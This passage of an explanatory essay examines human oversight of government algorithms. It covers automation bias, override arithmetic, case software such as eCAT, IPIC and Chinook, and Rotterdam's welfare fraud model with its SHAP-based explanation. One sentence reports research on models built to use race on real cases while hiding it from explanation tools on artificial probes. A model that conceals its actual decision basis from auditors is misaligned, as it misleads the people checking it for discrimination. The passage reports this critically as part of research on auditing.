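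The hotline staff could also draw on information that the score did not fully reflect, such as what the caller had told them. This is probably the most important condition. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2023) studied American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seemed more likely to use relevant information that it lacked. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found a compatible pattern. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to help on tasks where people alone were better than the AI.

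Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the output has more mixed results. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, such as delaying the advice, with 199 participants. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did, although people liked them less. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice, and some recorded a provisional answer before seeing it. Those who did were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer.

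Recording a reviewer's judgement before she sees the program's output is useful even if it does not improve accuracy. If a clerk writes "eligible" and changes it to "ineligible" after seeing the output, an investigator can see that the program influenced that case. With only her final answer, the investigator could not tell whether she agreed with the program or deferred to it.

More time can also help. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people relied less on an AI's initial suggestion when they had longer to think, and proposed giving reviewers extra time on cases where the AI's confidence is low. This would not help with errors made at high confidence, such as those of a program that treats every blank pay period as weekly and marks none of those cases as uncertain.

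A reviewer also needs to be able to disagree with the system without being punished. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* reports that a subsidiary of another insurer, UnitedHealth, set staff a target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of an algorithm's projection. Staff who missed it risked discipline. Extra work can also discourage disagreement. In a 2025 experiment with 2,784 people, Jacob Beck and colleagues found that participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to enter the correction themselves after flagging an error.

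### Overrides that add errors

Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and human reviewers check all 10,000. They reverse 30% of the wrong decisions but also 2% of the right ones.

| | Program was right | Program was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers kept the decision | 9,310 | 350 | 9,660 |
| Reviewers reversed it | 190 | 150 | 340 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

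The reviewers correct 150 errors and create 190 new ones. After review, 540 decisions are wrong (350 + 190), which is 40 more than if nobody had looked. A 2% rate of mistaken reversals sounds low, but it applies to 9,500 decisions, while the 30% applies to only 500. With N decisions, W of them wrong, and reviewers who reverse a share c of the wrong ones and a share s of the right ones:

errors after review = W − cW + s(N − W)

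Reviewers who catch 30% of the errors reduce the total only if they wrongly change fewer than 150 of the 9,500 correct decisions, or about 1.6%. This limit falls as the program improves. If an office bought a better program that made only 100 errors and kept the same review, the reviewers would correct 30 errors and introduce 198, which would raise the total from 100 to 268.

The example's override rate of 3.4% is not enough to determine any of this. After review, 160 errors would remain if all 340 reversals had corrected errors, but there would be 840 if all of them had replaced correct decisions with wrong ones.

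Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. If the 150 corrections restored rent subsidies to families who were about to lose their homes, and the 190 new errors were small overpayments, the review might be worth having. An office should therefore count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately.

### What an office must record to find out

To measure how well its clerks review, the housing office would need to expand the record described earlier to include each clerk's judgement before she saw the output and the correct answer for a sample of cases.

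Someone other than the clerks has to establish the correct answers, without seeing what either the program or the clerk decided, or the same bias could affect the check. In the example, checking all 340 reversals would show that the review did harm on balance, because 190 of them were wrong and 150 were right. To estimate how many errors the reviewers missed, the office would also need to check a random sample of the 9,660 decisions they kept. In a sample of 500, it could expect to find about 18 errors, which would suggest that the reviewers missed roughly 350 in total, although chance could shift that estimate a good deal.

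An office could also test its reviewers by planting errors. Airports test baggage screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A housing office could mix a few invented applications with known mistakes in with the real ones and count how many mistakes its clerks catch, as long as it sends out no letters about the invented applications. This would measure missed errors without waiting for a complaint, but only for the kinds of error it planted.

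Some decisions have no agreed correct answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can call a reviewer biased without knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. In hiring, the company that built a system and the company that uses it may define fairness differently, and it is unclear which definition the reviewer must follow. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove automation bias. That seems right for hiring but too pessimistic for the housing office, where a payslip can show what somebody earns.

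A company that measures outcomes may still see only some of them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, uses the example of a system that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100% fit. The outcomes it lists are how long hiring takes and how well the people hired later perform. Neither would reveal that the system scored a good applicant too low and the reviewer also rejected them, because the company never sees that person work. To find such errors, the company would have to hire some low scorers or have independent assessors rate a sample of them.

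### Who benefits from a rule requiring review

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of government algorithms. In a 2022 article he argued that these policies assume people can reliably spot a program's mistakes, which they mostly cannot. If reviewers lack that ability, a rule requiring review only makes the program look safe. Governments can then adopt systems that they would otherwise struggle to justify. When a system does harm, the rule also shifts responsibility from the officials who chose that system and the firm that built it to the front-line worker who was supposed to catch the error.

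Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system. The override arithmetic supports his demand for evidence, because a well-intentioned review with a plausible override rate can still do harm.

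In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the shift in blame as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control panel light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. In accounts of the accident, much of the blame fell on the operators, who had acted on what the panel showed.

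The housing clerk is in the same position if managers ask why she signed a refusal when her screen never showed the figures behind it. Cigna's medical directors fit the idea less well. ProPublica named three of them and reported their totals, although much of the responsibility lay with the executives who designed the process. But the directors were doctors signing medical judgements, and they had much more reason than a clerk to know what a signature implied.

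Defenders of mandatory review can reply that removing reviewers leaves the flawed system in place. Robodebt continued for years after the government took compliance officers out of most cases, and in Allegheny County, staff who could override the scores protected families from some of the faulty ones. This is a good argument for review by people who have relevant information and real authority, but it gives little support to a general rule that a person must sign off on decisions.

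Human review may have purposes besides accuracy. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), who are critical of how the law uses humans in automated systems, point out that a person may be included to treat people with dignity, slow the process down or be answerable for its result. A refused applicant may reasonably want someone to hear her side, even if that person is no better than the program at calculating incomes. If the aim is to slow the process down, a mandatory waiting period might cost less than a reviewer.

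Other defenders of human oversight accept much of the evidence and want stricter requirements. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) hold that an effective overseer needs the power to change outcomes, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. Johann Laux (2023) proposes "institutionalised distrust", designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may fail. Among other safeguards, overseers would have to justify their decisions, hold the role for limited periods and make some decisions jointly. Joint decisions are a safeguard only if the reviewers form their judgments independently, since two reviewers who see the same score before conferring may make the same mistake.

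## Government case software that shapes the official record

In a government office, the record of what reviewers saw and did comes mostly from the case software. Its designers choose which options an official can select, which choices she has to explain and what the system keeps. A file can therefore have an entry in every field and still lack something that mattered to the decision, because options may be missing from the screen, staff may have to explain only some of their choices, or the system may delete their notes. Critics have raised these concerns about eCAT, used by American disability examiners; IPIC, used in British immigration enforcement; and Chinook, used by Canadian visa officers.

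### eCAT and the reasoning an examiner cannot enter

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose disabilities keep them from working. An examiner makes the initial decision by working through up to five questions in an order set by regulation: whether the claimant is working, whether the impairment is severe, whether it is on the agency's list of disabling conditions, whether the claimant could still do a former job, and, if not, whether the claimant could do any other job. The Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, takes examiners through these questions on a series of screens. In 2011 the SSA Office of the Inspector General described eCAT as a web application for documenting the examiner's analysis and ensuring that the examiner considers all relevant policies.

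Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) that eCAT also limits what a court can see. Talbert writes that examiners must use the tool at the initial stage, and that it generates a standardised Disability Determination Explanation from their answers. This document becomes the agency's official account of the decision and a key part of the file that judges read on appeal.

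Suppose the law allows an examiner two ways to reason from the evidence to a result, but the software offers only one. The explanation of the decision will describe that one accurately. A judge reading it cannot tell whether the examiner considered the other way and rejected it, or whether the software never offered it. Nothing in the file would prompt the judge to ask, and the claimant cannot challenge the examiner's reasons for not using the other way, because the examiner never had to give any.

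Talbert's main example is a change in version 9.0. For the last of the five questions, the agency has medical-vocational rules that take account of a claimant's age, education and work experience. According to the Social Security Administration's manual (2024), when a rule "directs" a determination, the answer follows from the rule. When a rule serves only as a framework, the examiner must still judge how far the claimant's other limitations reduce the range of jobs they could do. Talbert reports that the agency announced in message AM 14056 that version 9.0 would stop examiners from "inadvertently" using Rule 204.00 to direct a determination.

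The agency's manual suggests that this change was too narrow to support Talbert's argument. In March 2024 the Social Security Administration was still giving examiners a worked example of a refusal that used Rule 204.00 as a framework. The claimant is a 30-year-old former food-mart clerk who has been too anxious to work with the public since she witnessed a robbery. So version 9.0 seems to have blocked one use of the rule but left its use as a framework available. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the agency regarded the blocked use as a mistake. If it was right, the change removed an error rather than a lawful line of reasoning, and may have protected claimants like the clerk from being refused without an assessment of how anxiety limited them.

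The example does support the more modest claim that the agency changed how a rule worked in every case by altering a program, without amending the regulation, and that a judge with one claimant's file would have seen no sign of the change. Talbert concedes that the case of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is stronger. ICE removed release as a possible recommendation in the software it uses to decide whom to detain, and one study estimated that this cut releases by half.

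Appeals also limit the damage more than Talbert acknowledges. An administrative law judge decides a disability claim afresh, and a federal court then reviews the agency's final decision, which is usually that judge's. The judge can therefore consider reasoning that eCAT left out, if somebody thinks to raise it at the hearing. Claimants who accept the initial refusal don't get a hearing.

It is also uncertain how many examiners still have to use eCAT. In a 2019 message, the Social Security Administration told examiners using a newer program, the Disability Case Processing System, to record several parts of their analysis there instead. In a July 2026 instruction, the agency told its medical advisers to enter their full analysis in the newer program. The US government's data catalogue still listed eCAT, as the Social Security Administration's *Electronic Case Analysis Tool* (2020), when officials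 updated the entry in December 2025. Moving to a new program would not answer Talbert's objection, since its screens could restrict examiners in the same way.

The agency can fairly reply that eCAT improved the files. The SSA's inspector general found in 2011 that it led to better documented determinations and helped the office that handles appeals, and an earlier inspector general review found it useful for documenting the analysis of initial claims. Required fields make a hurried examiner write down steps she might otherwise have skipped, and if all examiners have to consider the same policies, a claimant's result should depend less on who opens the file. But these reviews concern how well examiners document the reasoning they used, so a court can't learn from them which reasoning was unavailable.

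Talbert would have agencies disclose how such tools restrict and order an examiner's choices, and consult the public before a change that substantially alters the available reasoning or the pattern of results. He would exempt minor changes to the interface. Agencies could cover many of the remaining cases with a simpler measure, by including in each explanation the software version and a link to a list of that version's options. A claimant's lawyer could then at least see what the examiner had to choose from.

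### IPIC and reasons for disagreement only

The British Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, to recommend people for enforcement action and other immigration decisions. According to PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms*, IPIC began as a pilot in 2016 and later gained rules for preparing people's return, for failed applications under the EU Settlement Scheme and for referring people to other departments for sanctions. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* calls IPIC a secretive AI tool and says the group spent a year filing freedom of information requests before receiving any documents.

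The Home Office's description of the program sounds simpler than "AI". It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that each rule "includes or excludes certain conditions" to recommend an action that staff might consider next. It said it built the program so that staff could spend time on casework instead of searching for the next suitable record. A person could probably follow such rules easily, but the department keeps parts of them secret. In *Home Office* (2024), a ruling on a request for the rules, the ICO let it withhold those parts to protect immigration controls.

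UK immigration caseworkers must explain why they reject an automated recommendation but not why they accept one, PPC Land reports, citing training materials that Privacy International obtained. The annexes to Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) include a training guide and redacted manuals for caseworkers and managers.

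This looks like a sensible way to keep records. Someone who departs from a standard rule should have a reason, and the reasons can help managers find where the rule fails. Australia's health department also required a reason from aged-care assessors who used the override button. But if only disagreement takes extra work, busy staff will tend to disagree less, as participants did in Jacob Beck and colleagues' experiment. PPC Land describes the requirement as a built-in incentive to approve. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured the requirement's effect on IPIC's users.

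Requiring caseworkers to explain rejections in writing also distorts the record. Suppose the program makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and caseworkers doubt 60 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. If rejecting a recommendation takes one click, they reject all 60. If it takes a written explanation, they reject only the 20 they feel certain are wrong and accept the other 40 despite their doubts.

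| | Neither choice needs a reason | Only rejection needs a reason | Both choices need a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| Written reasons on file | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |

When caseworkers must give reasons only for rejecting a recommendation, they let through twice as many wrong ones, yet the acceptance rate rises from 94% to 98%. A manager who took that rate as a measure of accuracy would conclude that the program had improved. The file also looks more thorough, because it now contains 20 careful explanations, all for cases that somebody stopped to think about. For the other 980, nobody can tell from the record whether the caseworker read everything and agreed or clicked without looking.

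The column for reasons on both sides is too optimistic. Staff who had to write 1,000 explanations would soon paste the same sentence into most of them, and the work would take time from the casework that IPIC was meant to free them to do. The Home Office could instead ask for reasons on one in 20 acceptances, chosen at random after the caseworker has clicked. In the example, that would mean about 50 short explanations, and caseworkers couldn't rely on accepting to avoid writing one.

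The Home Office can also say that accepting a recommendation is only the start. It describes the output as a next action to consider, so a caseworker may well have to justify the action itself later. The missing reason matters little if the caseworker examines the person's circumstances before acting. But if she treats the recommendation as settled, nobody may have written down why this person's case came up and another's did not.

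On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner about IPIC and a second program, which the Home Office uses in reviewing the electronic tagging of migrants. The group's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025) argues that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review and do not know enough about the tools to challenge them. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) adds that the programs process sensitive categories of personal data on a large scale. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could be banned from using the algorithms unlawfully.

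If the British regulator asked for evidence from individual cases, as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber, the Home Office could produce its explanations for rejected recommendations. These would show that caseworkers were able to disagree. In a case where the caseworker accepted the recommendation, the department would need other evidence, such as a log of the documents the caseworker had opened.

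### Chinook and the notes that disappear

Canada's immigration department, known as IRCC, developed Chinook in 2018 to deal with a growing number of applications from students, workers and visitors. Chinook runs in Microsoft Excel. It takes applicants' details from the department's main database, the Global Case Management System, and displays them in columns, so officers don't have to click through multiple screens. It also supplies ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt.

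Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, stresses that Chinook is optional, uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. It also states that the department's separate analytics systems comply with Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A sample study in December 2020 found that Chinook made overseas offices 18–30% more efficient, partly by reducing delays from slow computer connections. This is a substantial benefit for applicants waiting for an answer, although the figure measures speed, not the quality of decisions.

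Officers can also type working notes into Chinook, but Chinook does not store them. A user manual compares them to post-it notes. IRCC defends not storing the notes as a privacy measure that avoids creating a new database of personal information. This argument is reasonable for applicants' details, because the main database already holds them and a second copy would only add risk. It is much weaker for the notes, because the department could save them in the main database.

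openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #7 for Citizenship and Immigration* records what happened when Jenny Kwan, a member of Parliament, asked whether the department deleted working notes. Pemi Gill, the official who answered, said that it never deleted officers' determinations or their rationale. Kwan repeated the question, and Gill asked her what working notes would be. She then said that anything pertinent to a decision was in the main database. A court later found that the main database contained everything in the Chinook spreadsheets except the working notes. Both statements can be true only if no working note is ever pertinent to a decision, and nobody can check that once the notes have gone.

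### What the Federal Court has decided

The government sought a court's approval for this practice in a case about something else. In December 2020 an officer at the Canadian consulate in Shanghai refused a study permit to Abigail Ocran, who is from Ghana. When she challenged the refusal, the government asked the court to decide whether officials' case files were incomplete without the Chinook spreadsheets. Ocran had not raised the point, and she objected to the government's evidence about it. In February 2022 Justice Andrew Little of the Federal Court (2022) dismissed her case but declined to answer the question because the parties did not dispute the contents of her file.

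Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, calls Ocran a test case for the approval of Chinook, and notes that this approval "never came". IRCC still found the judgment somewhat encouraging, because it was the first to mention Chinook by name and find the officer's reasons reasonable. In its briefing, IRCC admits that this means little because Ocran had not challenged the tool. Outsiders had to work to get even a basic account of how Chinook worked. The Investigative Journalism Foundation hosts *A-2021-70080* (2022), 103 pages that IRCC released after someone requested its records on two affidavits by one official, including the one in Ocran's case.

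Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start an elevator business in Canada, argued that artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook, the government's case software, had produced the refusal of his work permit. In March 2023 Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court (2023) rejected this argument because a visa officer had made the decision. He considered it "irrelevant" whether AI had helped, and said that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance". The court had only to ask whether the procedure was fair and the decision reasonable.

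Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled the officer's input, although IRCC says that Chinook contains none. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* partly explains this by noting that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked and that the government had not rebutted the applicant's claims about it. The ruling is therefore weak guidance on the tool itself. Its reasoning also has a gap, because a court can judge a decision by its stated reasons only if those were the officer's reasons. An applicant may want to dispute that when a tool supplies ready-made paragraphs.

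*Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reports that other applicants had mixed results in 2023. Raja lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer miss anything important. Safarian and Khosravi won. The officer's notes on Safarian consisted largely of stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. The judge found the reasoning illogical, though he did not object to stock phrases as such. In Khosravi's case, he warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.

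The fullest examination came in October 2024, in the case of Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian chemical engineer. She had run a production workshop and wanted to study management in Canada to run one better. An officer refused her because the plan did not seem a logical step in her career. Justice Michael Battista of the Federal Court (2024) set the refusal aside because the officer had not explained her doubts about Mehrara's detailed account. But he rejected the argument that Mehrara's file was incomplete without the material from Chinook.

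Battista regarded working notes as passing thoughts that the final reasons replace. He wrote that judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to read everything an official had thought along the way. He had a point, because officers may stop writing down their doubts if they expect a judge to read them all. But these concerns are about routine disclosure, which IRCC could avoid without destroying the notes. It could keep them until the time for a challenge has passed, and a judge could decide in a particular case whether to look at them.

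Under the ruling in Raja's case, applicants need evidence that Chinook affected the decision in their own case, but the material that might supply it has been deleted. Mehrara's lawyers did not apply for an order to produce the notes because there was nothing to produce. Battista replied that such an application was still the proper route, and that if it yielded nothing, a court could take the missing material into account when it judged the decision.

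Mehrara could win without the notes because the officer's reasons plainly failed to deal with her evidence. Other applicants may need the notes. For example, an officer might type "study plan fine, funds fine" as a working note and later refuse the application with a ready-made paragraph about an unconvincing plan. The officer may have changed her mind for a good reason or picked the wrong paragraph by mistake. If the paragraph fits the file well enough, a judge who sees only the final reasons has no cause to suspect either.

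Chinook's deletion of notes is harder to remedy than the gaps in the other two systems. The SSA can look up which options an old version of eCAT offered, if it kept the release notes, and an auditor can recheck a sample of the recommendations that British caseworkers accepted. Nobody can reconstruct a deleted note, and an officer who handles thousands of applications is unlikely to remember it.

Battista himself said that the "systematic daily deletion" of material from processing technology "may not reflect best practice", and that the missing material could matter in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators. Risk indicators are warnings about trends or features that the department associates with problems such as fraud. Some come from a program that searches incoming applications for patterns found in earlier ones with bad outcomes. Staff check the program's findings before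 any become indicators in Chinook. Mehrara's file had "N/A" in the relevant field, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were.

According to IRCC, any indicator on an application appears in the notes in the main database, so an applicant may be able to find out that one was present. But the department does not track the overall use of indicators, which makes it hard to find out whether officers refuse applicants with an indicator more often than similar applicants without one. It also withholds the keywords used for the indicators, saying that publishing them could help people commit fraud.

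Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from Mehrara's case that judicial review is a poor way to learn about the government's internal tools, and suggests access-to-information requests and changes to the law. Such requests have already produced some of what outsiders know about Chinook, but they cannot recover deleted notes. As of July 2026, Karas and Asadi found that the Federal Court had not barred IRCC from using such tools or held that using Chinook by itself makes a decision unfair. An applicant still has to connect the tool to a specific error in her case.

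## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model, examined from the inside

Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and choose which ones to investigate for breaking the benefit rules. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model, its code and the data behind it. They published their findings in March 2023, about a year after the city had stopped using the model for good. They could show which kinds of people the model ranked highest and how poor its data was, but they could not give any individual recipient a short explanation for her rank.

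### How the reporters got the model

Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam released more than anyone else. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues recount in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city first sent the code for training the model, a list of its inputs and their relative importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. Over the following year it added descriptions of the inputs and eventually the finished model, a file that turns a person's data into a score. The city released that file when it faced possible court action, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of the WIRED article.

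The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of charts showing the distribution of each input's values. When the reporters opened the page's source code, they found the real records behind the charts, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that "this should not have happened" and asked them to delete the data. The reporters restricted access to it and kept it until publication, because they judged the analysis to be in the public interest. Without the city's mistake, they would have had no real people's records to run through the model.

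The reporters needed nearly two years to gather the material. According to Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, the public first got a full picture of the model six years after its introduction. The process was even slower in Michigan, where lawyers fighting a faulty unemployment-fraud system still did not fully understand its design ten years after its launch.

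### Five hundred small trees

The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The version the reporters tested was trained on the records of 12,707 people the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken the rules, and the training program looked for patterns that separated them from the rest.

The model consists of 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions. One tree might first check whether a person is a woman, then whether she has children, then whether she has moved recently, and assign her a number based on the answers. A single tree of at most nine questions predicts badly, so the program uses gradient boosting, building each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. It then adds up a person's 500 numbers and scales the total to a risk score between 0 and 1.

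The trees use 315 inputs, including age, gender, the length of someone's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports. Caseworkers' subjective assessments supplied 54 of them. The model could not process the text of caseworkers' general comments, so the software turned any comment into a 1 and an empty box into a 0. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their notes. About half the people in the data had the code 0 for their native language, and the city did not know what that code meant.

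Each year the city rebuilt the model, ranked everyone on welfare and usually investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of the people with the highest scores. A city employee then decided whether each person was receiving the right benefit. The employee could clear someone, but by then that person had already been investigated, which for some meant a home visit by officials who went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

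### Changing one input at a time

The reporters first compared the scores of real groups, such as men and women. A difference between them might come from gender or from something that tends to go with it, such as age. To separate the two, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, left the rest unchanged, and scored both. They counted the top 10% of scores as high risk, following the city's own code.

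Women's average score was about 0.01 higher than men's in the real data, but almost 0.02 higher when only gender changed. The simple comparison hid part of the effect because something else about the women in the data was lowering their scores. With everything else equal, a woman was 1.25 times as likely as a man to count as high risk. For parenthood, the simple comparison overstated the effect. Parents were a little more than twice as likely as other people to count as high risk, but giving everyone one child raised the number of high-risk scores to only 1.09 times the expected level. Most of the gap therefore came from other things that parents have in common.

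Language mattered more. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be rated high risk when the reporters set the roughly 20 language inputs to poor Dutch instead of good Dutch. Combining several characteristics had an even larger effect. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high risk as a single Dutch man.

WIRED also showed how a few changes could move someone up the list. It changed a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, step by step, into "Sara", a fictional single mother. People with a higher rank were more likely to be investigated, and the high-risk range began at about rank 27,000.

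| Change | Places moved | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16,815 |
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

These ranks are approximate. The reporters did not have the city's real list, so they simulated 30,000 scores from an average and a spread that the city gave them.

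The training data was the model's weakest part. Age had by far the largest influence on scores, and younger people scored higher. But the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Officials had chosen to investigate many of the people in the data because of anonymous tips or checks on particular groups, such as all the men in one postcode. If neighbours report women more often than men, a model trained on the results may treat being a woman as a sign of fraud. The labels also did not separate fraud from honest mistakes on forms.

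According to the city's evaluation, the model was 50% more accurate than random selection. Random checks had found irregularities in about 21% of recipients, so if the evaluation measured the same thing, the model would have been right about roughly 32 of every 100 people it selected. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the city's performance graph, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but by this estimate about two-thirds of the people the model selected had done nothing wrong.

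The city withheld the labels showing which people in the data had broken the rules, so the reporters could show that being a woman or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score, but not whether the higher scores were mistaken. For language, the missing labels may not matter legally, since the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language to be indirect discrimination. For age and parenthood, they leave a gap in the evidence.

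### The city's reply

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of inputs four times before abandoning the model, and had decided that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The model's code included a test for whether it selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had never run that test, though it had run similar ones. In 2021, while officials were dealing with these problems, the city politician Richard Moti insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

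Sources disagree about when Rotterdam stopped using the model. Braun and colleagues say mid-2021, WIRED says late 2021, and *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the national Algorithm Register, gives February 2022. All three dates are earlier than the press investigation, so MIT Technology Review's later claim that the investigation forced the city to suspend the model must be wrong. Auditors deserve more of the credit for the suspension than the press. According to the Pulitzer Center, external auditors found in 2021 that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city's audit office also found that Rotterdam needed to keep better records of how it checked inputs for discrimination, according to a government answer to the Dutch lower house of parliament.

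The register is a poor substitute for the model. Its machine-translated English version lists age among the things the algorithm did not process, although the reporters found that age mattered most. Rotterdam has since abandoned its attempt to build a better model. In October 2025, Versteeg asked the city council to adopt rules that include logging for high-risk AI systems and regular checks on safeguards (*Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028*, 2025). Officials had not yet written the guidance on explaining algorithms to residents.

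### Dividing a score among its inputs

A recipient whom the city had investigated could in theory ask for her data, her score and her rank. If she also asked why she ranked so high, even someone with the model file would have had trouble answering. Her score was the sum of 500 numbers from decision trees that together may contain up to 4,500 questions. A question about children may come up only for women, so the same fact can raise one person's score and lower another's. The city also rebuilt the model every year, so explaining why someone was flagged in 2018 would require the 2018 version, but the reporters had the one from 2020 and 2021.

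Feature attribution methods try to answer her question by giving each input a share of the score. The best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It addresses a problem with step-by-step comparisons like the one in the table, where the size of each step can depend on the order. Suppose a much simpler model gives these scores:

| | Pays bills | Cannot pay bills |
|---|---|---|
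| Man | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Woman | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Compared with a man who pays his bills, a woman who cannot pay hers scores 0.20 more. If we change gender first, gender adds 0.05 and the bills add 0.15. If we change the bills first, they add 0.02 and gender adds 0.18. SHAP takes the average over every possible order, which gives gender 0.115 and the bills 0.085. The rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings among its members. For input i among n inputs, the share is

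φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other inputs. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the person's own values. With 315 inputs there are far too many sets to try them all, but faster methods exist for models made of trees.

The shares always add up to the difference between the woman's score and a comparison score, which makes them look more definite than they are. Her shares could change depending on which group the city compared her with, because Rotterdam's training data had far more rule-breakers than its welfare population. SHAP would probably also split the effect of poor Dutch among some 20 related language inputs, so language might not appear at all in a list of her five largest shares. Common versions of SHAP also mix one person's values with another's, which can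 produce impossible people, such as someone with two children who is not a parent. To avoid this, Braun and colleagues identified more than 130 rules linking Rotterdam's inputs and changed linked inputs together.

A dishonest developer can exploit the impossible people that explanation methods create. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that used a sensitive trait such as race to make decisions about real people, but ignored it in these artificial cases. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, then often identified a harmless input as the main cause. Even without such manipulation, an attribution shows only what moved the score. It doesn't show what would have kept the recipient off the list, as a counterfactual explanation would, or whether the city should have used that input.

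### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use models that people can understand for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. Her main objection is that a separate explanation cannot always match the model, because if it did, nobody would need the model. When the two differ, the person affected receives a false reason and cannot tell that it is false.

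Rudin's examples include a rule list for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending whose critics and developers measured fairness in incompatible ways. Anyone who reads the list can see that it counts being young and male against a defendant, and can argue about whether it should.

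The usual objection to simple models, that they make more mistakes, hardly applies in Rotterdam. The city's 500 trees had improved accuracy so little that a short list of rules could not have lost much. Paul de Laat (2017) explains in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that developers moved from single trees to hundreds because the combined predictions were more accurate. He would still put readability first, even if that meant losing some accuracy. Rudin disputes that readable models are usually less accurate when the data consists of meaningful facts in a table, such as age and income. Her case is weaker for images and speech, where single inputs mean little by themselves.

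### Amsterdam's Smart Check

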